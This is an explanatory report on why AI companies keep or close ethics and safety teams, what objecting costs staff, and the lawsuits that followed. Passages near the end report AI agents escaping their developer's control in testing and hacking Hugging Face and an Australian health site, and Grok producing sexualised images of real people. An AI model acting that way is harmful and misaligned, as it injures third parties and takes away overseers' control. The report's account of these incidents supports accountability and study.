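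The account fits the years before and after less well. In 2021 Google was expanding its responsible-AI staff, even after dismissing the two leaders of its Ethical AI team, and Twitter had just hired a director for its ethics team. After 2023 most of the closures were at OpenAI, which disbanded its Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams within 21 months. These teams also lasted for less time than some of the ethics teams that companies had cut. Meta's Responsible AI team and Google's Responsible Innovation team each lasted about five years, while Mission Alignment lasted about a year and a half and Superalignment less than 11 months.

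Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team but kept its Office of Responsible AI. Both worked on ethics, which makes this the clearest case in which the teams' subject can't explain why only one survived.

Timing may explain part of the pattern in 2022 and 2023, when Twitter, Microsoft and Meta were all making wider cuts. Most of the ethics teams already existed and were exposed to those cuts, while Superalignment and Preparedness did not exist yet. A company equally willing to cut both kinds of team would have produced much the same record if it had founded its catastrophic-risk team after the cuts.

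### Google DeepMind's safety researchers

DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had researchers working on the safety of advanced AI well before 2020. Jan Leike was one of them before he moved to OpenAI. Shane Legg, a co-founder, had spoken publicly about the danger of human extinction from AI since before the purchase.

The researchers kept their place when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, in April 2023. In August 2024 they wrote that their group, by then called AGI Safety and Alignment, had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far that year. That is growth of about 90% in some 20 months, though the percentages alone don't give the group's size. Legg was the group's executive sponsor, and part of the group tested Google's models for dangerous capabilities under the company's safety framework. In April 2025 members of the group published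 a long paper on their approach to AGI safety.

This is a good record of continuity compared with the others in the table. It is weaker evidence of authority, because no public dispute like Timnit Gebru's has shown how much Google would accept from these researchers.

### Usefulness to the product

The simplest explanation is that companies keep the staff who improve their products. Ethics staff act on this theory. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, a researcher given the pseudonym Kate said she very rarely used words such as "fairness" with product teams and instead told them, "I'm here to help you make a better product."

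Customers can have the same effect. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Two of those studies found that work on explaining a model's decisions gained support once managers saw that customers wanted it.

But some cases in the table don't fit this explanation well. Microsoft closed Ethics and Society even though it gave designers practical help, and kept the Office of Responsible AI even though its reviews can slow a product down. Usefulness may protect a team's members better than the team itself. When Meta broke up Responsible AI, most of the staff moved into a product division. If a team's skills help a product, managers have a reason to move its members into the product group, which can end the team.

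### Legal exposure

Staff who handle a legal duty should be harder to cut than staff who handle a voluntary promise. Privacy provides some evidence for this. In four surveys covered by Deng and colleagues' review, practitioners ranked concerns such as privacy, fairness and transparency. The rankings of fairness and transparency varied, but privacy came first in every survey, and it was also the concern with the best-established laws. Practitioners also used laws that had not yet taken effect, such as parts of the EU's AI Act, to argue for money and staff.

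This explanation fits Microsoft's central office, which turns laws into rules for product teams, but it fits OpenAI less well. California's SB 53 and the European code of practice already applied to OpenAI when the dispute over Preparedness arose in August 2026, but a company can usually comply with both without keeping a particular team.

A legal duty may help an office survive, but it doesn't guarantee that the office has the means to do its job well. Deng and colleagues describe studies of finance, recruitment and healthcare, where discrimination and privacy laws already applied. Companies there often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it. This fits Meyer and Rowan's argument that organisations often adopt formal structures to appear legitimate, even when those structures have little effect on their daily work.

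### Leaders' beliefs

Anthropic's founders started the company because they thought AI was dangerous, and a founder of DeepMind thought so too. Both companies still had catastrophic-risk researchers years later. Twitter lost nearly its whole ethics team within a week of changing owners.

Treating a team's survival as proof that company leaders believed in it is circular, so testing this explanation requires evidence of their beliefs from before the outcome. OpenAI's leaders had publicly warned about superintelligence before the company closed its Superalignment team, which counts against the simple version of the explanation. Leaders can believe in a danger without believing that a particular team is the best way to reduce it.

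Teams seem to last longer when they have a senior sponsor who can win arguments over resources and who stays at the company. Shane Legg remained at DeepMind, and Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's co-founders, became its responsible scaling officer. OpenAI's Superalignment team lost Ilya Sutskever's influence six months before the company dissolved it. These are only a handful of cases, and a sponsor may also leave because the company has already lost interest in the work.

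### Scarcity of skilled staff

A company is probably less likely to close a team if it could not easily rehire the members. In 2023 few people had experience in alignment research, and most of them could also help train models. OpenAI offered Superalignment's remaining members other jobs, and Anthropic hired Leike soon after he left. Twitter, by contrast, laid off nearly all of its ethics staff.

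A shortage of skilled staff can also hurt a safety team, because managers want the same people for other projects. Deng and colleagues found that companies often assigned software engineers and data scientists to model development first, leaving few for fairness testing and related work. They also found shortages of staff in design, policy and work with users. These jobs were often insecure where they existed at all, so the shortages did not mean that companies were competing to hire.

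The scarcity of machine-learning researchers therefore predicts whether a company will keep a safety researcher better than it predicts whether the safety team will survive. A company short of such researchers has good reason to keep the ones who work on safety, but it may prefer to have them work on the next model.

### Political climate

Political pressure may sometimes help ethics teams. Facebook's Responsible AI team got more money and staff in 2018, weeks after Republicans complained of bias.

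The dates don't support blaming the later closures on the return of Donald Trump, who has rejected many restrictions on AI. Every closure or break-up of an ethics team in the table happened before he took office again in January 2025, as did two of OpenAI's three team closures. Google dropped its list of forbidden applications two weeks after his inauguration. That decision fits a political explanation better, but it changed the company's principles and did not close a team.

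National institutions may matter more than the party in power. One study in the review by Deng and colleagues found that Germany's tradition of works councils, which give employees a formal say in company decisions, helped make ethical rules part of normal practice. Most of the companies in the table are American and have no such councils.

None of the five explanations accounts for every row. Legal exposure is probably the main reason Microsoft kept a central office, and a lasting senior sponsor is probably the main reason teams lasted at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Usefulness and scarcity help explain why so many people kept their jobs when their teams disappeared. But there are only 14 teams at six companies, and several explanations often predict the same outcome, so nobody can measure how much each one contributed.

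### Responsibility without a budget

Whether a team survives depends largely on executives, who rarely explain their decisions in detail. Researchers have found it easier to ask staff about their work, and the answers help explain why a team can exist for years without gaining much authority.

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. The interviewees worked on responsible AI in jobs ranging from engineering to law and marketing. More than half did this work alone, and 11 did it unofficially, in their own time. One of the researchers, Rumman Chowdhury, later led Twitter's ethics team.

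The volunteers sometimes had to prove that a problem existed before their employer would pay anyone to look for it. At several organisations, managers created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models being prepared for customers. Most organisations acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press or a legal requirement. Some staff therefore asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem.

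Even staff with an official role often had no budget of their own. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* describes people who find that a dataset is biased and then have to ask the product team to pay for a new one. The product manager also decides whether there is time for testing. An ethics worker can therefore be responsible for fairness without controlling the money or time needed to achieve it.

More recent studies found the same problem. According to Deng and colleagues, more than 120 of the 161 studies mentioned that companies often gave responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. In studies from 2024 and 2025, practitioners said that deadlines had forced them to test for bias only superficially. Small start-ups had even fewer resources for this work, since many were struggling to survive.

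### Persuasion and reorganisation

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* is based on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and about 40 hours of observation at talks and events in 2022. Interviewees said product teams were generally friendly. Ethics staff ran into difficulty when a recommendation needed time or threatened a launch, because they could not insist on it.

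They relied on tact instead. Dave, a trust-and-safety worker, tried to find out who had the most influence on a product team so he could make sure that person was there when he presented his results. Another, Ayesha, said she had to ration her messages to engineers carefully. Staff put more effort into teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on those that did not, though the teams most in need of a review may be the least likely to welcome one. As a result, a product could get a thorough review or hardly any, depending on who ran it.

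Some managers did not know about their company's ethics staff. The researchers asked ten product managers at large technology companies whether they had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. Of the six who replied, only one had. A director in the same study said he had never needed to consult the fairness team because his company was well managed and ethical problems "rarely surface", although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

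Frequent reorganisations made persuasion harder. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects his colleagues had already tried. He thought managers treated the organisation chart like a website, making small changes to see whether the numbers improved. Engineers can still write code after changing teams, but reorganisations particularly harm ethics staff, even when no hostility is intended, because their influence depends on personal relationships that they then have to rebuild.

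When Rakova and colleagues presented early results at a workshop, several groups of participants asked for employees, review committees and board members to have the power to veto an AI system. They also wanted nobody to be able to overrule a decision to stop.

### Measures that reward launches

Companies also judge most employees by numbers that ethics work rarely improves. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on fieldwork in the industry and interviews with 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Most of those interviewed led teams or had some formal responsibility for ethics. One said that employees earned rewards for revenue, product launches, clicks and time spent on a site. At nearly every meeting of ethics staff the researchers attended, people discussed how to include some measure of ethics in annual performance reviews.

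Such a measure is hard to design because the main result of good work may be that nothing bad happens. An interviewee told Metcalf and colleagues that ethics never makes a company money but "can save you a lot of money".

The intern with three bosses faced this problem. His job was to find evidence that slowing the spread of some content would save his company more money than it cost. He never saw evidence strong enough to convince managers, and the company kept favouring engagement.

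A poorly chosen number can also do harm. Engineers in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* asked what score on a fairness test, such as 80% or 85%, would be good enough, but there was often no legal or scientific answer. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed thought misleading measures were a bigger threat than having none. If a company sets a target of 85%, a product team can meet it and stop looking for unfairness, even if the test leaves out the people the product harms most.

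Deng and colleagues cite recent studies of companies that have started counting good documentation of a model's tests towards practitioners' performance targets. This gives practitioners a reason to do a tedious job well, but it rewards them for recording a test even if the test leads to no changes.

### Who bears the risk of objecting

An ethics worker who raises a concern about a product takes on a risk that the company as a whole does not. If the product turns out to be harmless, colleagues may remember only the delay, whereas many people share the blame if the worker says nothing and the product causes harm.

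Dave had started the AI ethics work at an earlier employer. He left because he realised that he might be the one to discover a serious problem around the time of a launch, and that nothing would protect him if he reported it. He said companies often expected people to recommend cancelling a launch when they were too junior to make that decision. Other interviewees thought the risk was greater for women and people from minorities, and several mentioned Gebru's departure from Google.

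In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers in general about their ethical concerns, which ranged from military uses to spam. They received 115 survey responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Worries about money or immigration status limited what some engineers could do about their concerns. An engineer whose visa depends on the job has much more to lose by objecting than a colleague with citizenship and savings.

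Widder and colleagues found that objections to a bug were easier to resolve than objections to a company's main goals. One engineer reported a possible error in safety software for construction cranes, and the company investigated at once and found a mistake in the data. Another, who worked for a payday lender, objected to the business itself but felt that raising this would be useless, because the founders would simply have let him leave.

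The same difference could matter for catastrophic-risk staff. Asking for a better filter doesn't change the company's plans, but proposing not to train a certain kind of model may challenge its whole strategy. The three researchers OpenAI fired in 2026 had argued for limits of the second kind, though the company denies that it fired them for this.

Developers often keep working despite their doubts. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a 2024 survey of 421 developers, conducted for researchers in Oslo. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. This suggests that many doubts never become formal objections, though regret does not prove that a project did harm.

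### How far the studies can be trusted

The interview studies were small, and their participants were not typical of everyone who does this work. Rakova and colleagues found some participants through earlier interviewees, who may have recommended people with similar views. Widder and colleagues recruited engineers who already had ethical concerns, and warned that their results could not show how common any concern was. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* is based on 25 interviews, though more than 150 people were contacted. Many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who declined may have had the worst experiences, or may have been content and seen no reason to take part.

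The review by Deng and colleagues covers far more people but has the same problems. Of its 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. A complaint that appears in 120 of the studies is clearly widespread, but the studies did not sample companies at random, so they don't show that three-quarters of companies neglect the work. Five of the nine reviewers worked at Microsoft, which has an interest in how people see the field.

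Conditions have also improved since the earliest interviews. Studies from 2023 onwards describe more specialised jobs, regular fairness tests and mandatory checks before release. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and by 2023 they thought people were taking AI ethics more seriously. Because the interviewees were the same, the change is less likely to come from who was chosen, but the finding still relies on their impressions.

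The review stopped collecting studies in August 2025, before the models and incidents of 2026. Those studies most often examined fairness testing, documentation and explaining models' decisions, so they provide much more information about ethics staff than about people who test whether a model can hack a company or escape its operators' control. Catastrophic-risk staff may have advantages that the interviewees lacked, such as written thresholds and scarcer skills. But Superalignment's trouble getting chips suggests that such staff can depend on other managers just as much.

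## What companies and staff lost after the departures

Google lost the goodwill of many researchers within days of dismissing Timnit Gebru. Financial losses are much harder to find. OpenAI's revenue, for example, roughly tripled in the year it closed its Superalignment team. Lawyers have since begun to cite departed safety staff in court. The staff who left risked money, their careers and sometimes the freedom to talk about their old jobs.

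### Google's standing among researchers

In December 2020, nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 outside supporters signed an open letter about Gebru's dismissal. The signers asked the company's research leaders to explain why they had rejected her paper. The employees who signed were about 2% of the workforce at Alphabet, Google's parent company.

The pressure grew after Google fired Margaret Mitchell. In March 2021 the organisers of FAccT, the fairness conference that had accepted the paper, suspended Google's sponsorship for the year. Luke Stark, who studies AI ethics at Western University in Canada, turned down a $60,000 research award from the company. In May three groups that support under-represented researchers, Black in AI, Queer in AI and Widening NLP, said they would stop taking Google's money. Gebru had co-founded Black in AI, so its decision was less surprising than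 the conference's.

These refusals saved Google money but lost it the goodwill that the money had been buying among the same researchers it had impressed by hiring Gebru and Mitchell. The people who refused gave up funds that were small for Google but large for them, which is good evidence that their objection was sincere.

A few employees left too. David Baker, an engineering director who had worked at Google for 16 years, and Vinesh Kannan, a software engineer, resigned over Gebru's treatment. Samy Bengio, her manager, left in April 2021 and joined Apple. He had publicly supported her but didn't publicly cite the dismissals as his reason for leaving. Alex Hanna, a member of the Ethical AI team, left in early 2022 to work with Gebru again.

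The damage was mostly confined to researchers who cared about the social effects of AI. Google's researchers kept publishing at FAccT, and Alphabet's revenue rose 41% in 2021.

### Moves between companies

OpenAI lost researchers to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Jan Leike went there in May 2024, and John Schulman, Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner also joined. Anthropic gained people who knew how OpenAI trained its models and had experience that few others had. Goldman lists Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov among the others who left OpenAI in 2024.

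Leike and his former colleagues could continue their research at Anthropic, so OpenAI's loss was not necessarily a loss to AI safety. Some people who left OpenAI later moved again. Schulman left Anthropic after about six months and joined Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Two of the start-up's other co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

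Ilya Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, raised $1 billion within months of its founding. By April 2025 investors valued it at $32 billion, though it had no product. The valuation gives some idea of what a famous researcher is worth to investors, but they were probably paying at least as much for his record of making AI more capable as for his interest in safety.

In 2025, the venture capital firm SignalFire published figures that seem to measure the wider movement of staff. It estimated that 80% of Anthropic's employees stayed for at least two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI, and that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way.

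These numbers cover employees in general, so they can't show that anyone moved because of safety. Anthropic's staff also had shares that were rising quickly in value, which gave them a strong reason to stay. SignalFire is not a neutral source, because it invests in technology companies and sells its knowledge of the job market to the start-ups it backs.

Ratios of moves between companies can also mislead if they aren't adjusted for company size. Suppose OpenAI has 4,000 engineers and Anthropic has 1,000, and 2% of each group joins the other company in a year. Then 80 people move to Anthropic and 20 move to OpenAI, a ratio of four to one, even though engineers at the two companies are equally likely to switch.

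### OpenAI's growth after the departures

If losing safety staff hurt OpenAI's business, the damage isn't visible in its headline figures. The table gives its annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) near the end of each year, along with ChatGPT's weekly users and the company's valuation.

| Year | Annualised revenue | Weekly users | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $2 billion | 100 million (November) | Over $80 billion (share sale, February 2024) |
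| 2024 | About $6 billion | 300 million (December) | $157 billion (October) |
| 2025 | Over $20 billion | 800 million (October) | $500 billion (October) |

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 and raised $6.6 billion that October. Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage left and his AGI Readiness team closed the same month. In 2025, investors led by the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to put in another $40 billion. By June 2026, investors valued OpenAI at over $850 billion, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026).

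The departures may have cost OpenAI money even though its revenue grew quickly. A company can triple its revenue and still earn less than it would have otherwise. Suppose OpenAI's revenue would have reached $6.6 billion in 2024 if its safety researchers had stayed. Their departures would then have cost it $600 million a year, and nobody could have seen the loss in its accounts. The departures could also have raised revenue, if the company launched products sooner because fewer people objected.

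A fair comparison would have to allow for at least four other influences. Demand for AI was rising everywhere. OpenAI's computing power roughly tripled each year, and Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, wrote that revenue had followed it. Commercial executives and product researchers were also leaving, so the comparison would have to separate their departures from those of safety staff. Growth may also cause departures, because a fast-growing company may turn towards products, which makes safety researchers want to leave.

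Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic doesn't show whether losing safety staff hurt OpenAI's business. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about ninefold in 2025 while OpenAI's roughly tripled, but Anthropic started from a much smaller base and sold mainly to businesses. A convincing study would need many similar companies, some of which lost their safety staff for reasons unrelated to their business. Only a handful of companies work at the frontier of AI, and none of them lost its safety staff for such reasons.

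Work on controlling highly capable models may not prove useful until such models exist, so a company that neglects it could appear to be doing well for years. When something goes wrong, other people may bear much of the damage, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, and that damage would never show up in OpenAI's revenue.

### xAI, a company with few safety staff

xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to make the chatbot Grok, never built a large safety team that it could lose. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that the team had only two or three members for most of 2025. CNN reported that three people who worked on safety had announced their departures in the weeks before Grok caused an international scandal.

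From late December 2025, X users asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, so that they appeared nearly naked. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and authorities in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. In January xAI first limited the feature to paying users on X and then said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing.

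xAI kept its investors during the scandal, announcing on 6 January that it had raised $20 billion, though they had presumably agreed to most of the deal earlier. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI a month later. By mid-February, half of xAI's 12 founders had left. Musk attributed recent exits to a reorganisation. Former employees complained to The Verge that the company neglected safety, but that does not show why the founders left.

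Musk replied to such criticism that safety was everybody's job at his companies, and he dismissed separate safety departments as powerless and meant to calm outsiders. Some teams at other companies fit that description well. But even if safety is everybody's job, someone has to be able to say no to a release, and apparently nobody did before Grok's image feature reached the public. xAI added restrictions within weeks, which suggests that it could have added at least some of them earlier.

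The case can't show what a bigger team would have achieved. Musk wanted Grok to be more permissive than its competitors, so he might have overruled 50 reviewers as easily as three.

### Departed staff as evidence in court

When a safety researcher warns executives and then resigns, the warning can become evidence that the executives knew about a danger. Florida's attorney general made this argument when he sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, accusing them of deceiving the public about ChatGPT's safety.

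The Florida Attorney General's complaint describes the closure of OpenAI's Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. It quotes an email in which Leike told OpenAI's directors that the company was "going off the rails on its mission" and putting safety third, behind products and more capable AI. It also cites William Saunders, a former member of Leike's team, as a critic of rushed launches. The complaint alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o.

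No court has tested these claims, and most of the material about staff comes from press reports, including the email, which first appeared in The New Yorker. Some of the history in the complaint is also doubtful. It dates the pledge of computing power to 2022, but OpenAI announced the pledge in July 2023. A footnote attributes the resignations of Sutskever and Leike to the rushed review of GPT-4o, although Sutskever testified that he left for a new project and Leike described a much longer disagreement. OpenAI replied, according to Action News Jax, that it worked continuously to strengthen its safeguards and that hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT for legitimate purposes.

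Private plaintiffs use the same material. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes Leike's remark about "shiny products" to support the claim that OpenAI knew GPT-4o was dangerous. Leike's posts were about the company's priorities and did not mention GPT-4o, so they are weak evidence of what executives knew about that model.

Former staff have also influenced regulators more directly. Public Citizen, a consumer group, cited the exits of May 2024 in arguing to California's attorney general that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo and Saunders told the legislator behind a Californian safety bill that OpenAI's objections to it "do not seem in good faith", according to Goldman. The governor vetoed the bill. The following spring, nine former employees were among more than 30 people who asked the attorneys general of California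 and Delaware to intervene in OpenAI's restructuring, Fortune reported. Soon afterwards, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control. The letter was only one source of pressure, but the attorneys general later obtained formal commitments about the board's safety committee.

If plaintiffs can use staff warnings as evidence against a company, executives might conclude that they should hire fewer people to write warnings, or ask them to write less. A company with many safety researchers will have many written warnings in its files, while a company with hardly any may have nothing for a plaintiff to quote. Courts can weaken that incentive by also treating the absence of any serious review as a fault.

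### California's suit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing dangerous models despite having evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

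The state claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. It also claims that the company's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a danger to a whole community. Bonta wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

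He also wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The total would depend on what the court counted as a violation. The state says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted a misleading statement to each of a million customers, the penalty would be $5 billion.

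OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the suit seemed to target one company for a problem all the major AI developers had found, and said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. Pusateri denied this, saying OpenAI had briefed Bonta's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face (Detrow and Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state points to an agent that broke into an Australian government health site in June. No court has ruled on these claims.

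In the introduction to its complaint, California blames "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth". Unlike Florida, it does not base its opening argument on the treatment of safety staff, and it does not mention the teams OpenAI closed or the three researchers it fired. It mentions current and former employees there only as people who have warned of a possible loss of control over AI. The state's case is about whether OpenAI's daily practice matched its public promises, and California could win or lose without anyone determining why any researcher left.

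Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Detrow and Myrow that discovery in the suit, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Those documents might include warnings from employees, though a settlement could keep them private.

### The federal inquiry and other legal pressure

An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating the AI industry, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Detrow and Myrow say the investigation followed the attack on Hugging Face, but Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Such investigations can take years. Nothing public suggests that this one concerns how companies treat their safety staff.

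Companies with a better reputation for safety have also faced legal scrutiny. Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Four days before California sued OpenAI, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) seeks a court order covering all five, although the companies' safety staffs differ greatly.

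These cases arose mostly from what the companies' products and agents did. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, and a coalition of 15 states has demanded information about the July attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Better-supported safety staff might have prevented some of the incidents, but nobody has shown that yet, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of this to the loss of safety staff.

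A safety promise can also create legal trouble for a company even if no accident occurs. Nolan (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by the company's own framework, which would violate California's SB 53. OpenAI disputed the claim and said the framework's wording was ambiguous.

### Exit agreements at OpenAI

The staff who left faced a more immediate financial threat. On 17 May 2024, the day Leike published his criticism, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Employees who refused could lose their vested equity, the share of the company's future profits that they had already earned.

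Kokotajlo refused to sign, even though he expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. He ultimately kept the equity. His refusal is some of the best evidence of sincerity in this history, because someone who didn't believe his own warnings would hardly have been willing to give up so much to remain free to repeat them.

Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should not have existed, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. He may have signed without noticing the clause. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released them from the ban on criticizing the company unless it had also promised not to criticize them.

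A clause like this can keep people quiet even if the company never enforces it. An employee with $1 million at stake who sees a one-in-ten chance of losing it by speaking out faces an expected loss of $100,000. Outsiders can therefore infer little from the silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024.

In July 2024 an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements, like OpenAI's, had banned criticism, and said Anthropic would stop enforcing those terms.

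### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two had links to Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI.

They argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", a phrase that the Florida Attorney General later quoted. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, they wrote, because those laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the dangers of AI were not illegal. They asked companies to:

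- stop banning criticism of risks, or punishing it by taking away money that staff had earned;
- create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee may sincerely believe that the other channels have failed when managers have considered the warning and disagree with it, and disclosing a secret can't be undone. But without such a right, a company can set up a reporting channel, ignore the warnings it receives and still dismiss anyone who goes further. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline.

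That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had also made employees give up rewards for reporting misconduct and ask permission before talking to regulators. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make such reports.

### Whistleblower protection now in force

SB 53 has met part of the letter's demands since January 2026. Safety staff in California can report a specific and substantial danger even if no law has been broken, as long as it comes from a catastrophic risk. If they sue over a punishment, they must show that their report contributed to it. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished them anyway. This matters because employers can nearly always offer another reason, as Google did with Mitchell's use of company files.

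The protection covers only safety staff, so an engineer on a product team who discovers a danger by chance may have to rely on older laws about illegal conduct. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A tester worried about a flattering chatbot or a biased hiring tool would probably not qualify. The law does not protect disclosures to journalists.

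Bonta's office has invited anyone with information about its case against OpenAI to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. SB 53 gives OpenAI's safety staff a safer way to respond than their predecessors had in 2024, but they would still risk their working relationships, which no law can protect.

### Later careers

The best-known people who left have mostly done well. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute in December 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations. Mitchell became chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face. Rumman Chowdhury, from Twitter's ethics team, started a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Kokotajlo founded a forecasting group and was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about humans losing control of AI. Brundage set up an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies.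 Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, opened an investment fund that managed more than $1.5 billion by the following year.

These careers suggest that a famous dispute can give a researcher a larger audience than the old job did. They are weak evidence of what lesser-known staff lose by objecting, such as a junior reviewer who resigns quietly or an engineer who loses a visa along with the job, because reporters follow people who are already well known. In their new roles, Gebru and Brundage can publish what they like about AI companies, but they can't go directly to an engineer and ask for a change before a launch.
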